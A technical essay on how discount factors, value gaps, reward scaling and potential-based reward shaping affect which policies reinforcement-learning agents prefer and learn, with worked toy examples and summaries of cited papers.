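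Discounting favours a chance of finishing very quickly, and this kind of risk-seeking can make a robot slower on average even when it is certain to reach its goal. In another of Koenig's tasks, an agent must build a stack of three blocks in given colours. It can paint a block, which takes three minutes and always works, or put one block on top of another, which takes one minute and fails nine times out of ten. One plan always takes six minutes, and no plan has a shorter average time. When Koenig's results are converted into a discount factor per minute, this plan is the best for γ above about 0.39. For γ below about 0.01, the best plan takes 21 minutes on average but can finish in three. These discount factors are extreme, but 0.01 per minute is the same as about 0.93 per second.

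Koenig and Liu apply this interpretation to their robots that move among traps. They describe discounting as a model of agents that are "optimistic in the face of uncertainty", and use it to work out exactly when the best plan risks a trap.

A constant step cost does not prevent the problem as long as γ stays below 1. A robot at the bottom of the stairs then accumulates a discounted total of at most 1/(1−γ) times the cost of one move, so a small chance of falling adds only a small amount to the average cost. Without discounting, the total is infinite, so even a one-in-a-million chance of falling gives a route an infinite average cost, and any route that is certain to arrive in a finite average time is better. This is why, with undiscounted step costs, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, as *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000)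 established. The argument requires the step costs to continue after the robot falls. If the run and its costs ended at the bottom of the stairs, falling would let the robot avoid further step costs.

The reversal also requires a trap, meaning a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal with certainty. Koenig proves that if the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state, the plan with the highest average exponential utility always reaches it. A plan that sometimes misses the goal must sometimes enter a state from which it never reaches the goal, and it earns nothing from then on. In at least one of these states, a different action would give the agent some chance of reaching the goal, and that chance has a positive value. Switching to that action would raise the plan's score, so the original plan could not have been the best.

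The corridor with rising costs has no trap, and the robot still stays at the wall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem uses Koenig's utility function and the corridor uses ordinary discounting. Koenig's function multiplies the score by γ for each unit of cost, while ordinary discounting multiplies each cost by γ for every move before it and adds up the discounted costs. Under Koenig's rule, walking to the door would be worth γ¹⁵ and staying at the wall would be worth 0, so the robot would walk at any γ above 0. The two rules agree when every move costs the same.

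The theorem also suggests a way to remove the danger while keeping the discount. Koenig deletes every state from which the agent cannot be certain of reaching the goal, and every action that might lead to such a state, then looks for the best plan. This keeps every plan that is certain to reach the goal and leaves the agent no way into a trap. Koenig and Liu call their version the Selective State-Deletion Method. For the robot by the staircase, it would remove the short route and leave the detour. But the planner has to know where the traps are, and an agent that learns by trial and error does not know this at the start.

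Deletion also fails if every route carries some risk, because no plan is then certain to reach the goal and the starting state itself would be deleted. For such tasks, Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, replaces the single sum with two criteria applied in order. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Among these, it chooses the one with the lowest average undiscounted cost, counting only the runs that reach the goal. No reduction in cost can then make up for even a slightly lower chance of reaching it. A robot following this rule would take a 10,000-move detour to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of falling.

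## If the ranking is right but the gap is tiny, will the agent still learn to reach the goal?

When moves are reliable and only the door gives a reward, the best discounted policy goes to the door at every γ between 0 and 1. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the values of its policies. If the error in an estimate is larger than the gap between two policies' values, the agent may pick the worse policy. How small the gap can be before this happens depends on where the errors come from.

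### Policies that are nearly the best

A policy is *ε-optimal* in a state if its value there is within ε of the best attainable value. Many learning algorithms guarantee only ε-optimality. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states a typical guarantee: with probability at least 1−δ, the agent's policy is ε-optimal in its current state on all but a limited number of steps. The designer chooses ε and δ. Researchers call such algorithms PAC-MDP. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and an MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal model of a task with states, actions and rewards.

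A policy that never moves is therefore ε-optimal whenever reaching the goal is worth less than ε. Denis proves a similar result for tasks with a distracting reward: however small ε is, there is a task in which some ε-optimal policy earns less per move in the long run than another policy would. The proof uses the fact that, just above the threshold discount factor, walking to the large reward is better than staying at the distracting one by an arbitrarily small amount. For a reward of 1 that is ten steps away and a distracting reward of 0.01, the threshold is 0.631. At γ = 0.64, walking is worth 0.0320 and staying 0.0278, so an algorithm with ε = 0.01 may return the policy that stays. The gap exceeds 0.01 only when γ is above about 0.65.

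Denis defines the *policy gap* in a state to measure how hard it is to tell such policies apart. It is the smallest difference in that state's value between a given policy and any policy that takes a different action there. The action gap instead assumes that the agent takes the second-best action once and then acts optimally. In the example, staying for one move and then walking loses γ¹⁰ − 0.01, or 0.0015 at γ = 0.64. Staying forever repeats that loss on every move, with discounting, so it loses 1/(1−γ) times as much, or 0.0042.

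Denis prefers the policy gap because it compares whole policies, which makes sense for a guarantee about a policy's value. But an algorithm that chooses by comparing estimates for single actions has to detect the smaller action gap. Denis also proves that in at least one state, which he calls a pivot state, the policy gap shrinks to zero as γ approaches the threshold. Someone searching for the threshold by raising γ in small steps would find the policies hardest to distinguish where the best policy changes.

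### Denis's experiments

Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, a PAC-MDP algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate for every action in every state, and after each move it shifts that action's estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Delayed Q-learning starts every estimate at the highest possible return. After trying an action in a state a fixed number of times, it lowers the estimate only if the average result is lower by more than a set margin.

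He calculated the threshold for a task with a distracting reward and ran the algorithm five times at each of two settings, with δ = 0.1:

| | γ = 0.84724541 | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ε | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Runs that learned to go to the larger reward | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean policy gap at the start | 0.00046 | 0.0025 |
| Mean number of steps before learning stopped | 26 billion | 100 billion |

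At ten moves a second, 26 billion steps would take more than eighty years. All five agents at that setting ended up with the distracting reward, even though γ was above the threshold.

These runs show that the guarantee allows the wrong policy, but they don't show how large a gap the algorithm needs. Denis changed γ and ε together, so the effect of either one is unclear. Both policy gaps are also far below their tolerances, about 110 times smaller at the lower γ and 39 times smaller at the higher. The guarantee would have allowed the wrong policy at γ = 0.85 too, so something else must explain why all five runs avoided it.

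The figure of 0.00046 is also doubtful. Denis says the lower γ exceeds the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰. The gap is zero at the threshold and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so if it is 0.0025 at γ = 0.85, it should be around 10⁻¹⁰ at the lower γ. The reported gaps also vary a little between runs, which exact gaps would not, so Denis probably computed them from the agents' learned estimates. If the true gap is that small, the agents that "failed" were choosing between two policies that were practically tied under their training objective. Denis also gives the distance between 0.85 and the threshold as 0.015275, but his own values give 0.00275. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that a footnote describes as work in progress.

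Making ε smaller than the gap would address this, but the agent may then need far more steps to learn. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit on the number of steps on which the agent may do worse than guaranteed, and this limit grows with 1/ε⁴ and with 1/(1−γ)⁸. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.00046 would raise it more than a hundred million times. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (2025) lists two better limits for other algorithms, which grow with 1/ε² and 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

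*Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019) constructs small tasks in which delayed Q-learning very probably needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ steps, so some of the slowness is real even though an upper limit may be pessimistic. Distance makes this worse because, at γ = 0.9, every 22 additional moves reduce the value of the goal to a tenth, and even a limit that grows with 1/ε² then rises a hundredfold.

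### How many runs does it take to see the gap?

Randomness in the returns causes a similar problem without any built-in tolerance. Suppose an engineer compares two policies by running each of them n times and averaging the returns. The returns of each policy have a standard deviation of σ. To detect a gap g with 80 per cent probability, in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the engineer needs about

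n = 15.7 × (σ/g)²

runs of each policy. For σ = 0.01 and a goal on the tenth move, the numbers are:

| γ | Value gap | Runs of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00195 | 410 |
| 0.3 | 0.00002 | 4 million |
| 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 1.6 million billion |

At γ = 0.9 the gap is 0.387, almost forty standard deviations, so a single run of each policy is enough to rank them. Each extra move needed to reach the goal multiplies the number of runs required by 1/γ², which is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.1.

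Lowering γ shrinks the value of a distant goal towards zero, but it doesn't shrink the noise in the return at the same rate. If every reward contains independent noise with standard deviation s, the return of an endless run has a standard deviation of s/√(1−γ²), which is never less than s because the first reward isn't discounted. This calculation assumes that the noise comes from something other than the goal. If the goal gives the only reward and the agent observes it exactly, a single arrival shows that the policy can reach the goal, however small the discounted reward is.

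An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs can't reduce the noise by collecting more. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, analyses a simple case of this. Two policies pay the same step cost until move T, when one reaches the goal with probability p and the other with probability q. Seen from move t, their values differ by γᵀ⁻ᵗ(p − q). Zhang then assumes that the estimation error follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, with a spread of b. The probability that the gap is larger than the error is at most

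2γᵀ⁻ᵗ/(eb), where e ≈ 2.718.

This is because the error must fall within a window no wider than 2γᵀ⁻ᵗ, and the Gumbel density never exceeds 1/(eb), so the probability that it does is at most 2γᵀ⁻ᵗ/(eb). With b = 0.01 and nine moves between t and T, this is at most 14 per cent at γ = 0.5 and less than one in ten million at γ = 0.1.

Zhang presents this as one mechanism, not as a general proof that learning from recorded data fails. The formula for the gap no longer holds if one policy can reach the goal well before move T. The error model, which keeps b fixed while the gap shrinks, is also an assumption. If the errors shrank along with the values, the result could be quite different.

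### A chain of fifty states

In the Microsoft Research paper *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors*, Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether small gaps are why low discount factors work badly. Their task is a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end. Reaching the left end gives a reward of 1, reaching the right end gives −1, and all other rewards are 0. The agent chooses left or right and has a 75 per cent chance of moving that way. Otherwise it moves the opposite way. Always choosing left is the best policy at every γ above 0, so a ranking reversal can't affect the result. The performance criterion is 1 if the agent has learned to choose left in all 50 states and 0 if it is wrong in even one.

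The experiment also removed the need to explore. The learning algorithm repeatedly swept through every state, updating both actions, so the agent could not fail by never finding the reward. An agent that has to explore can easily fail this way. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used another chain, with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. It reports a score of 2,435 for Q-learning with occasional random moves and 7,090 for an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar actions.

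Van Seijen and colleagues varied both γ and how the agent stored its estimates. A table has a separate entry for each state, which is impractical when there are many states. The agent then uses a *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable weights that several states share. They used tiles, each with one weight and covering a few neighbouring states. The estimate for a state is the sum of the weights of all the tiles that cover it. They tried tiles 1, 2, 3 and 5 states wide, where a width of 1 is the same as a table. The wider tiles overlapped in a way that still allowed the weights to represent any set of values exactly.

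They measured performance over the first 10,000 sweeps and again between sweeps 100,000 and 110,000. The table worked well at every discount factor. With wider tiles, final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, which was higher for wider tiles. So a tiny gap alone did not make the agent fail, but it did fail when states also shared weights, even though the right weights existed.

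Two further experiments tested whether small action gaps hurt performance. In the first, van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every action gap 100 times larger. If small absolute gaps were the problem, the agent should have performed well at lower discount factors than before. In the second, they raised all values by 100, by adding 100(1−γ) to the reward for each ordinary move and 100 to the reward for a move that ends the run. This keeps the absolute gaps the same but makes them much smaller relative to the values, so performance should have dropped if small relative gaps were the problem. Neither change made a significant difference to performance.

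If the weights start at zero, multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies every update, estimate and error by 100, so the order of the actions after each sweep stays the same, apart from rounding. Because the agent's errors on this chain grow with the rewards, the experiment doesn't show what larger rewards would do when the errors have a fixed size.

### Gaps of very different sizes

Van Seijen and colleagues propose that low discount factors cause trouble because they make the action gap far larger in some states than in others. Take a simpler chain with reliable moves and a reward of 1 at the left end only. In a state n moves from that end, one step in the wrong direction costs two moves, so the action gap is

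γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ⁺¹ = γⁿ⁻¹(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.1, the gap is 0.99 next to the reward and about 0.000000001 ten moves away. An error of 0.001 is harmless next to the reward, but ten moves away it is a million times larger than the gap. When states share weights, an update that improves the estimate near the reward can easily cause an error of that size elsewhere.

The *action-gap deviation*, κ, measures this unevenness. It is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of the action gaps, taken over every state that has one. If κ is 1, a gap is typically ten times larger or smaller than the middle of the range. On the simpler chain with 50 states, κ is about 14.4 at γ = 0.1, 4.3 at γ = 0.5 and 0.6 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying all rewards by 100 adds 2 to every logarithm, which leaves κ unchanged, and adding 100 to every value doesn't change the gaps. The explanation therefore fits both of the experiments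 that ruled out the other explanations.

Learning algorithms commonly minimise the squared error of their estimates, and van Seijen and colleagues suspect that this pushes the errors towards a similar size in all states. But the agent needs an error smaller than the action gap in each state, and at a low γ this requires errors that differ by many orders of magnitude between states. This mismatch may explain why uneven gaps matter so much, though the researchers say the idea needs more experiments.

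### Learning the logarithm of the value

To test their explanation, they needed a method that makes the gaps more even without changing the best policy. Their *logarithmic Q-learning* learns a transformed value,

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d,

where x is the ordinary value and c, d and k are settings. On the simpler chain, with c = 1 and γᵏ small enough to ignore, the action gap becomes

ln γⁿ⁻¹ − ln γⁿ⁺¹ = 2 ln(1/γ).

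The gap no longer depends on the distance n. At γ = 0.1, it is 4.6 in every state. The term γᵏ is needed because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also sets the smallest value the method can represent accurately, roughly that of a reward k steps away. If k is too large, actions with zero value get very large negative transformed values, and the gaps become uneven again.

When outcomes are random, averaging logarithms underestimates an action's value, because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. If an action leads to values of 1 and 0.01 equally often, its true value is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The method therefore averages in two stages. It first moves the ordinary value a small part of the way towards the new result, then moves the transformed value towards the logarithm of this updated value. Van Seijen and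 colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the same values as in ordinary Q-learning if the step sizes meet standard conditions and the first stage's step size shrinks to zero.

Negative rewards are another problem because negative numbers have no logarithm. Adding a constant such as 1 to all values would avoid this, but the logarithm is almost a straight line near 1, so small gaps would stay small. The method instead learns values for the positive and negative rewards separately, each as a positive quantity, and subtracts the second from the first to choose an action.

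Microsoft Research reports that on the original chain, with rewards at both ends, an agent using logarithmic Q-learning had learned the best policy after 100,000 sweeps at every discount factor tested. Early performance also improved at high discount factors. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the rewards, the chain and the best policy were unchanged. But the gaps became even only for the positive rewards. For the negative ones, κ remained high at some discount factors, and the agent still succeeded. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a penalty usually requires looking only a few steps ahead. If so, uneven gaps do harm only when the agent has to act on a distant reward.

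They then applied the method to DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and compared the result, LogDQN, with DQN on 55 Atari games. Both played with "sticky actions", meaning that the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. LogDQN did better overall. In tests on six of the games, LogDQN did best at γ = 0.96 and DQN at γ = 0.99, which correspond to horizons of 25 and 100 steps.

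We can learn much less about low discount factors from the Atari results than from the chain. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 on the six games, but saw no improvement. They suspect that the other settings, chosen for DQN at a high γ, no longer suited the agent. They also doubt that a better match between the discounted objective and the game score fully explains the success at γ = 0.96. For lack of time, they had tuned LogDQN with an older version that didn't handle randomness properly.

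### When does the size of the gap matter?

Denis's experiments and the chain seem to disagree about small gaps because their errors are of different kinds. Delayed Q-learning has a tolerance that the designer sets in advance. If the rewards became 100 times larger and ε stayed the same, a gap of 0.0025 would become 0.25 and exceed a tolerance of 0.1. On the chain, the errors come from the shared weights and grow with the rewards, so making the rewards larger doesn't help. The absolute size of the gap matters when the error has a fixed size, as with a tolerance, rounding or outside noise. When one approximator is used for all states on the chain, the variation in the gaps from state to state matters instead.

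Neural networks may also be sensitive to the size of the gap relative to the values themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five common algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games in tasks that never end. All five performed poorly when the same constant was added to every reward. In such a task, the constant changes neither the best policy nor any action gap, but it raises every value by the constant divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward adds 100 to each value. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports the same weakness and removes it by subtracting the average reward, so the approximator mainly has to fit the differences between states and actions. Adding 100 to every value made no difference on the chain, but the chain had only 50 states and a linear approximator, so that result probably doesn't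 carry over to large networks.

Gaps can also cause trouble when they all shrink together. If an agent acts more often, each action lasts for less time and so matters less. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the action gap shrinks in proportion to the length of a time step, while the value of the state hardly changes. According to the paper, this is why methods based on action values fail in continuous time. Acting ten times as often makes every gap about ten times smaller but leaves κ almost unchanged, so uneven gaps can't be the cause. The remedy is to learn the difference between an action's value and the state's value, divided by the length of the time step.

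There seems to be no direct test of van Seijen and colleagues' explanation from 2024 to 2026. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to many other transformations and to rewards split into several channels, but that doesn't test the explanation. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is relevant to van Seijen and colleagues' suspicion about squared error. It replaces squared error with log-loss, a measure normally used for predicted probabilities, and finds that this can help, although the two performed about equally well on the Atari game Asterix. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) measures action gaps on 57 Atari games but averages them over states, so the results can't show how much the gaps vary from state to state.

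### Wrong order far from the goal

More recent work on agents that learn from recorded data has focused on whether value estimates rise steadily towards the goal. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that they often don't beyond a certain distance from the goal, so the agent frequently mistakes a move towards the goal for a move away from it. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) reproduces the problem at γ = 0.99 by adding random errors, proportional to the values, to the updates. It counts how often the estimate falls from one state to the next along the best route. Even small errors produced many such falls, and longer routes had more.

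With a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, a state 200 moves from the goal has a value of −86.6, and the next state on the route is better by only 0.135. A 1 per cent error in the value is more than six times that difference, so it can reverse the ranking of the two states. With an arrival bonus, neighbouring values differ by 1 per cent at any distance, so the same proportional error is less harmful far from the goal than it is with a step cost.

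Removing the discount doesn't solve this problem. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model with γ = 1, in which a state's value is minus its distance from the goal and the error grows in proportion to that distance. The values of neighbouring states always differ by 1. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the value, the agent almost never ranks two neighbours in the wrong order when they are ten moves from the goal. At 200 moves, it does so 36 per cent of the time.

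Comparing states that are further apart makes mistakes less likely, which is one reason some agents first choose an intermediate destination and then work out how to get there. In the same model, an agent 200 moves from the goal almost never misjudges a destination 25 moves closer, but at 2,000 moves it gets the same comparison wrong 19 per cent of the time.

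## Can larger rewards, penalties or hints repair the objective?

A designer who can't raise γ can still change the rewards. In the corridor with rising costs, where the robot stays at the wall at γ = 0.9, the designer could increase the reward for reaching the door, penalise waiting, or reward the robot for getting closer to the door. Some of these changes leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so they can't undo a ranking reversal. Others change the ranking, but not always as the designer intended.

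### Multiplying every reward by the same number

Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Rewards affect which policy is best only through their ratios to one another. At γ = 0.9, the robot's return is −10 if it stays at the wall and −11.43 if it walks to the door. Multiplying the rewards by 100 changes these returns to −1,000 and −1,143, and the robot still stays.

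The size of the rewards can still affect what an agent learns. Multiplying the rewards by 100 made no significant difference on van Seijen and colleagues' chain, but the agent in that test used a linear approximator. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together, on a small game called Catch, with twelve runs at each of three reward scales. It also tested a version with Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network has to learn.

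| Rewards multiplied by | Score of A2C | Score of A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The best policy is the same in every row, but A2C learned it only at the middle reward scale. Pop-Art fixed this when the rewards were too large. When they were too small, A2C scored close to a random player with or without Pop-Art.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why large rewards cause trouble. With a squared error and plain gradient descent, doubling the values a network has to learn quadruples the updates to its lower layers, so a step size that suits small rewards is far too large for large ones. The paper's method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the learning targets. It subtracts the mean from each target and divides the result by the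 standard deviation before training the network on it. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions stay the same.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of each update to the recent size of the gradients, already seems to cancel many differences in reward scale. The size of this benefit could not be measured, because the same agent played almost at random with plain gradient descent, whatever the learning rate.

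### How large must the goal reward be?

Raising only the goal reward does change the ratios. Suppose the robot in the corridor with rising costs gets a bonus B on its fifth move, when it reaches the door. The bonus is worth Bγ⁴ at the start, so the robot walks if

Bγ⁴ > (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴) − 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Extra discounted cost of walking | Value at the start of a bonus of 1 | Bonus must exceed |
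|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 0.656 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.0625 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.0001 | 1,234 |

The extra loss from walking is smallest at γ = 0.1, but the robot needs by far the largest bonus there, because discounting removes almost all of the bonus's value. A bonus large enough at position 0 is also large enough everywhere else in the corridor, since the best route from position 0 passes through all the other positions.

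In Denis's task, where the agent can collect a small reward r on every move or walk D steps to a larger reward R on every move, the condition γᴰ > r/R gives

R > r/γᴰ.

For r = 0.01, D = 100 and γ = 0.9, the larger reward must exceed about 377, which is more than 37,000 times the distraction's reward. If the goal gives its reward only once, on the same move, that reward must exceed about 3,765. At γ = 0.99, these thresholds fall to 0.027 and 2.73.

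Choosing the reward, like choosing γ, requires an upper limit on the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 377 is enough for a goal 100 steps away, but a goal 120 steps away needs nearly 3,100.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, consider changing all the rewards to compensate for a low γ. In the simplest version, the designer divides the reward on move t by γᵗ⁻¹. This cancels the discount, so an agent that maximises the discounted sum of the new rewards also maximises the undiscounted sum of the old ones. Tessler and Mannor prove that suitable replacement rewards exist for tasks with a known time limit and any γ above 0, but these rewards generally have to depend on time as well as the state. The new rewards can also be enormous. At γ = 0.1, dividing by γᵗ⁻¹ multiplies a reward on the tenth move by a billion.

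Their method learns the replacement rewards from the agent's own runs. It looks for rewards that give higher discounted sums to runs with higher undiscounted totals. In one test grid, every step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gives −0.5. With the original rewards and γ below about 0.7, the best discounted policy is to stay in the puddle, for a total of −11, although walking to the goal would give −6.5. On a simulated hopping robot, the learned rewards improved performance at discount factors up to 0.99. Above that, training became unstable and the method did not help.

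### Side effects of a large bonus

Take the robot that can pass a staircase or make a detour. When the arrival bonus is the only reward, its size has no effect on the risk that the robot accepts. But suppose the designer has also set a penalty of 100 for falling. The short route reaches the door in five moves but has a 10 per cent chance of a fall on the third move, which ends the run. The detour takes fifteen moves and always works. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

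| Bonus for reaching the door | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50.9 | 22.9 |

The robot switches to the short route once the bonus exceeds about 22.4. A designer who raises the bonus to draw the robot away from a distraction may therefore also make it less careful on the stairs. The penalty for falling matters less as the bonus grows, and the robot's choice approaches the one it would make without that penalty.

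A bonus that is too large can also change the route when there is no risk. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, and that minimises its average cost per move without discounting. They prove that the bonus must lie between two limits if the robot is to keep using the cheapest route. Suppose the cheapest route takes ten moves and costs 10, a faster one takes five moves and costs 20, and the robot can also circle elsewhere at a cost of 0.5 per move. With a bonus below 5, the robot circles and never reaches the goal. With a bonus above 30, it takes the faster route because it can collect the bonus twice as often.

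Large, rare rewards also make learning harder. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output numbers up to 1,023, but gave it a target of 65,535 once in every thousand samples. Plain gradient descent did best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the rare target but slowed learning on the others. With Pop-Art, the network could use a step size ten times larger. The experiment had no agent or goal, but a bonus of 1,234 in a task whose other rewards are between −1 and −5 would probably cause similar trouble.

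### Adding the same amount to every step

Designers often add a small penalty to every step to make an agent hurry, or a small reward to keep it running. If runs never end, adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, as in Wan and colleagues' tests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use the same fact in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for agents that maximise the long-run average reward, because the constant adds b to every policy's average.

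If a run ends after T moves, though, adding a constant b to every reward changes the return by b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), which depends on T. A penalty on every step therefore gives the agent an incentive to end the run sooner, whether or not it reaches the goal.

Suppose a goal 20 steps away gives a reward of 10, and a pit 2 steps away gives a penalty of 5. The run ends at either one. Without discounting or step penalties, the goal scores 10 and the pit scores −5. With a penalty of 1 per step, the goal scores 10 − 20 = −10 and the pit scores −5 − 2 = −7, so the agent jumps into the pit. It still does so with discounting at γ = 0.9, where the goal scores −7.43 and the pit scores −6.40.

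The agent chooses the goal again if the goal reward and the pit penalty together exceed the total penalty for the 18 extra steps. In the example they add up to 15, which is less than the 18 for the extra steps. The designer could raise the goal reward above 13, raise the pit penalty above 8, or lower the penalty per step below 0.83.

A positive constant has the opposite effect, because it rewards the agent for keeping the run going. If every step earns b, an agent that ends the run at a goal gives up all later step rewards. With discounting, ending the run is worthwhile only if the goal reward exceeds bγ/(1−γ), which is 9b at γ = 0.9 and 99b at γ = 0.99. The distance to the goal does not change this threshold, because discounting reduces the goal reward and the lost step rewards by the same factor.

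Van Seijen and colleagues added b to the reward for every ordinary move on their chain and b/(1−γ) to the reward for the last one. Every run then gains the same amount, so a designer can use this correction to make a constant harmless. A designer can also keep a step cost of 1 from making the pit attractive by adjusting only the final move, and only when it leads into the pit. A penalty of 1/(1−γ) on that move makes falling in early at least as bad as never arriving.

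### Hints that cancel out

Adding a constant takes no account of where the agent is. A hint does, for example by giving the robot a reward for getting closer to the door. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that never changes the best policy, which researchers call *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

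γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in state z after T moves, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The potential of every state in the middle of the run cancels in the same way, leaving

γᵀΦ(z) − Φ(s₀).

If the first of these two terms is zero, every run that starts in s₀ gets the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies can't change.

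In an endless run, γᵀΦ(z) shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer has to give every terminal state, whether pit or goal, a potential of zero, and do the same for the last state of a run that a time limit cuts short.

In the corridor with rising costs, the designer might use minus the distance to the door as the potential, so that position 0 has a potential of −5 and the door has 0. At γ = 0.9 this gives:

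| | Walking to the door | Staying at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward on each move | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 0.5 for ever |
| Discounted sum of shaping rewards | 5 | 5 |
| Return without shaping | −11.43 | −10 |
| Return with shaping | −6.43 | −5 |

The robot gets a larger hint for each step towards the door than for each push against the wall, but the hints for pushing never stop. Both policies gain exactly 5 from the hints, so the robot still stays at the wall.

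Shaping also does not enlarge the gaps between policies. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states that shaping lowers the best attainable value of each action in a state s by Φ(s). Because this amount is the same for every action in s, shaping changes neither the action gap nor the value gap between any two policies.

Shaping can still help an agent learn faster by revealing the action gap sooner. In the dry corridor with an arrival bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, if each state's potential is its best attainable value, a step right from position 0 brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and a push against the wall brings 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.656 = −0.066. The agent can tell the two actions apart after trying each once. Without shaping, Bellman's method took five sweeps to carry any information about the door to position 0. But shaping doesn't change the size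 of the gap, which is 0.066 with or without it. At γ = 0.1 the gap is 0.00009 either way, so noise of a fixed size would hide it just as well with shaping as without.

A designer seldom knows the best values in advance and has to guess the potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model that interprets images to help supply these potentials by estimating how close the agent is to the goal. Wrong estimates may slow learning, but they can't change the best policy. The method keeps improving its potentials during training, and the paper cites an earlier proof that such changes also leave the best policy the same. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and concludes that how the speed of these changes relates to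 the stability of learning is still unresolved.

### Hints that act as a bonus

A designer can easily break the condition on terminal states by accident. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses the robot's position as the potential, from 0 at the wall to 5 at the door. This differs from minus the distance only by a constant of 5, so the designer may not notice that the door now has a potential of 5 instead of 0. The term γᵀΦ(z) then adds 0.9⁵ × 5 = 2.95 to the return for walking, raising it from −11.43 to −8.47. The return for staying still remains −10, so the robot walks to the door.

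The hint repairs the reversal only because it contains a hidden bonus. A terminal potential of 5 is equivalent to a bonus of 4.5 on the fifth move, which is more than the 2.17 the robot needs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each shaping reward normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added. No move follows the end of a run, so the agent keeps the last state's potential. If a pit had a high potential, the same mistake would reward the agent for falling into it.

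*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops the requirement that terminal potentials be zero to speed up learning, even though this can change the best policy. Under that requirement, if only the goal gives a reward, all runs from the same start that end without reaching the goal have the same return, whether the agent finished next to the goal or far away from it.

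Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environments, so a designer needs to know more about the task to use one safely. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

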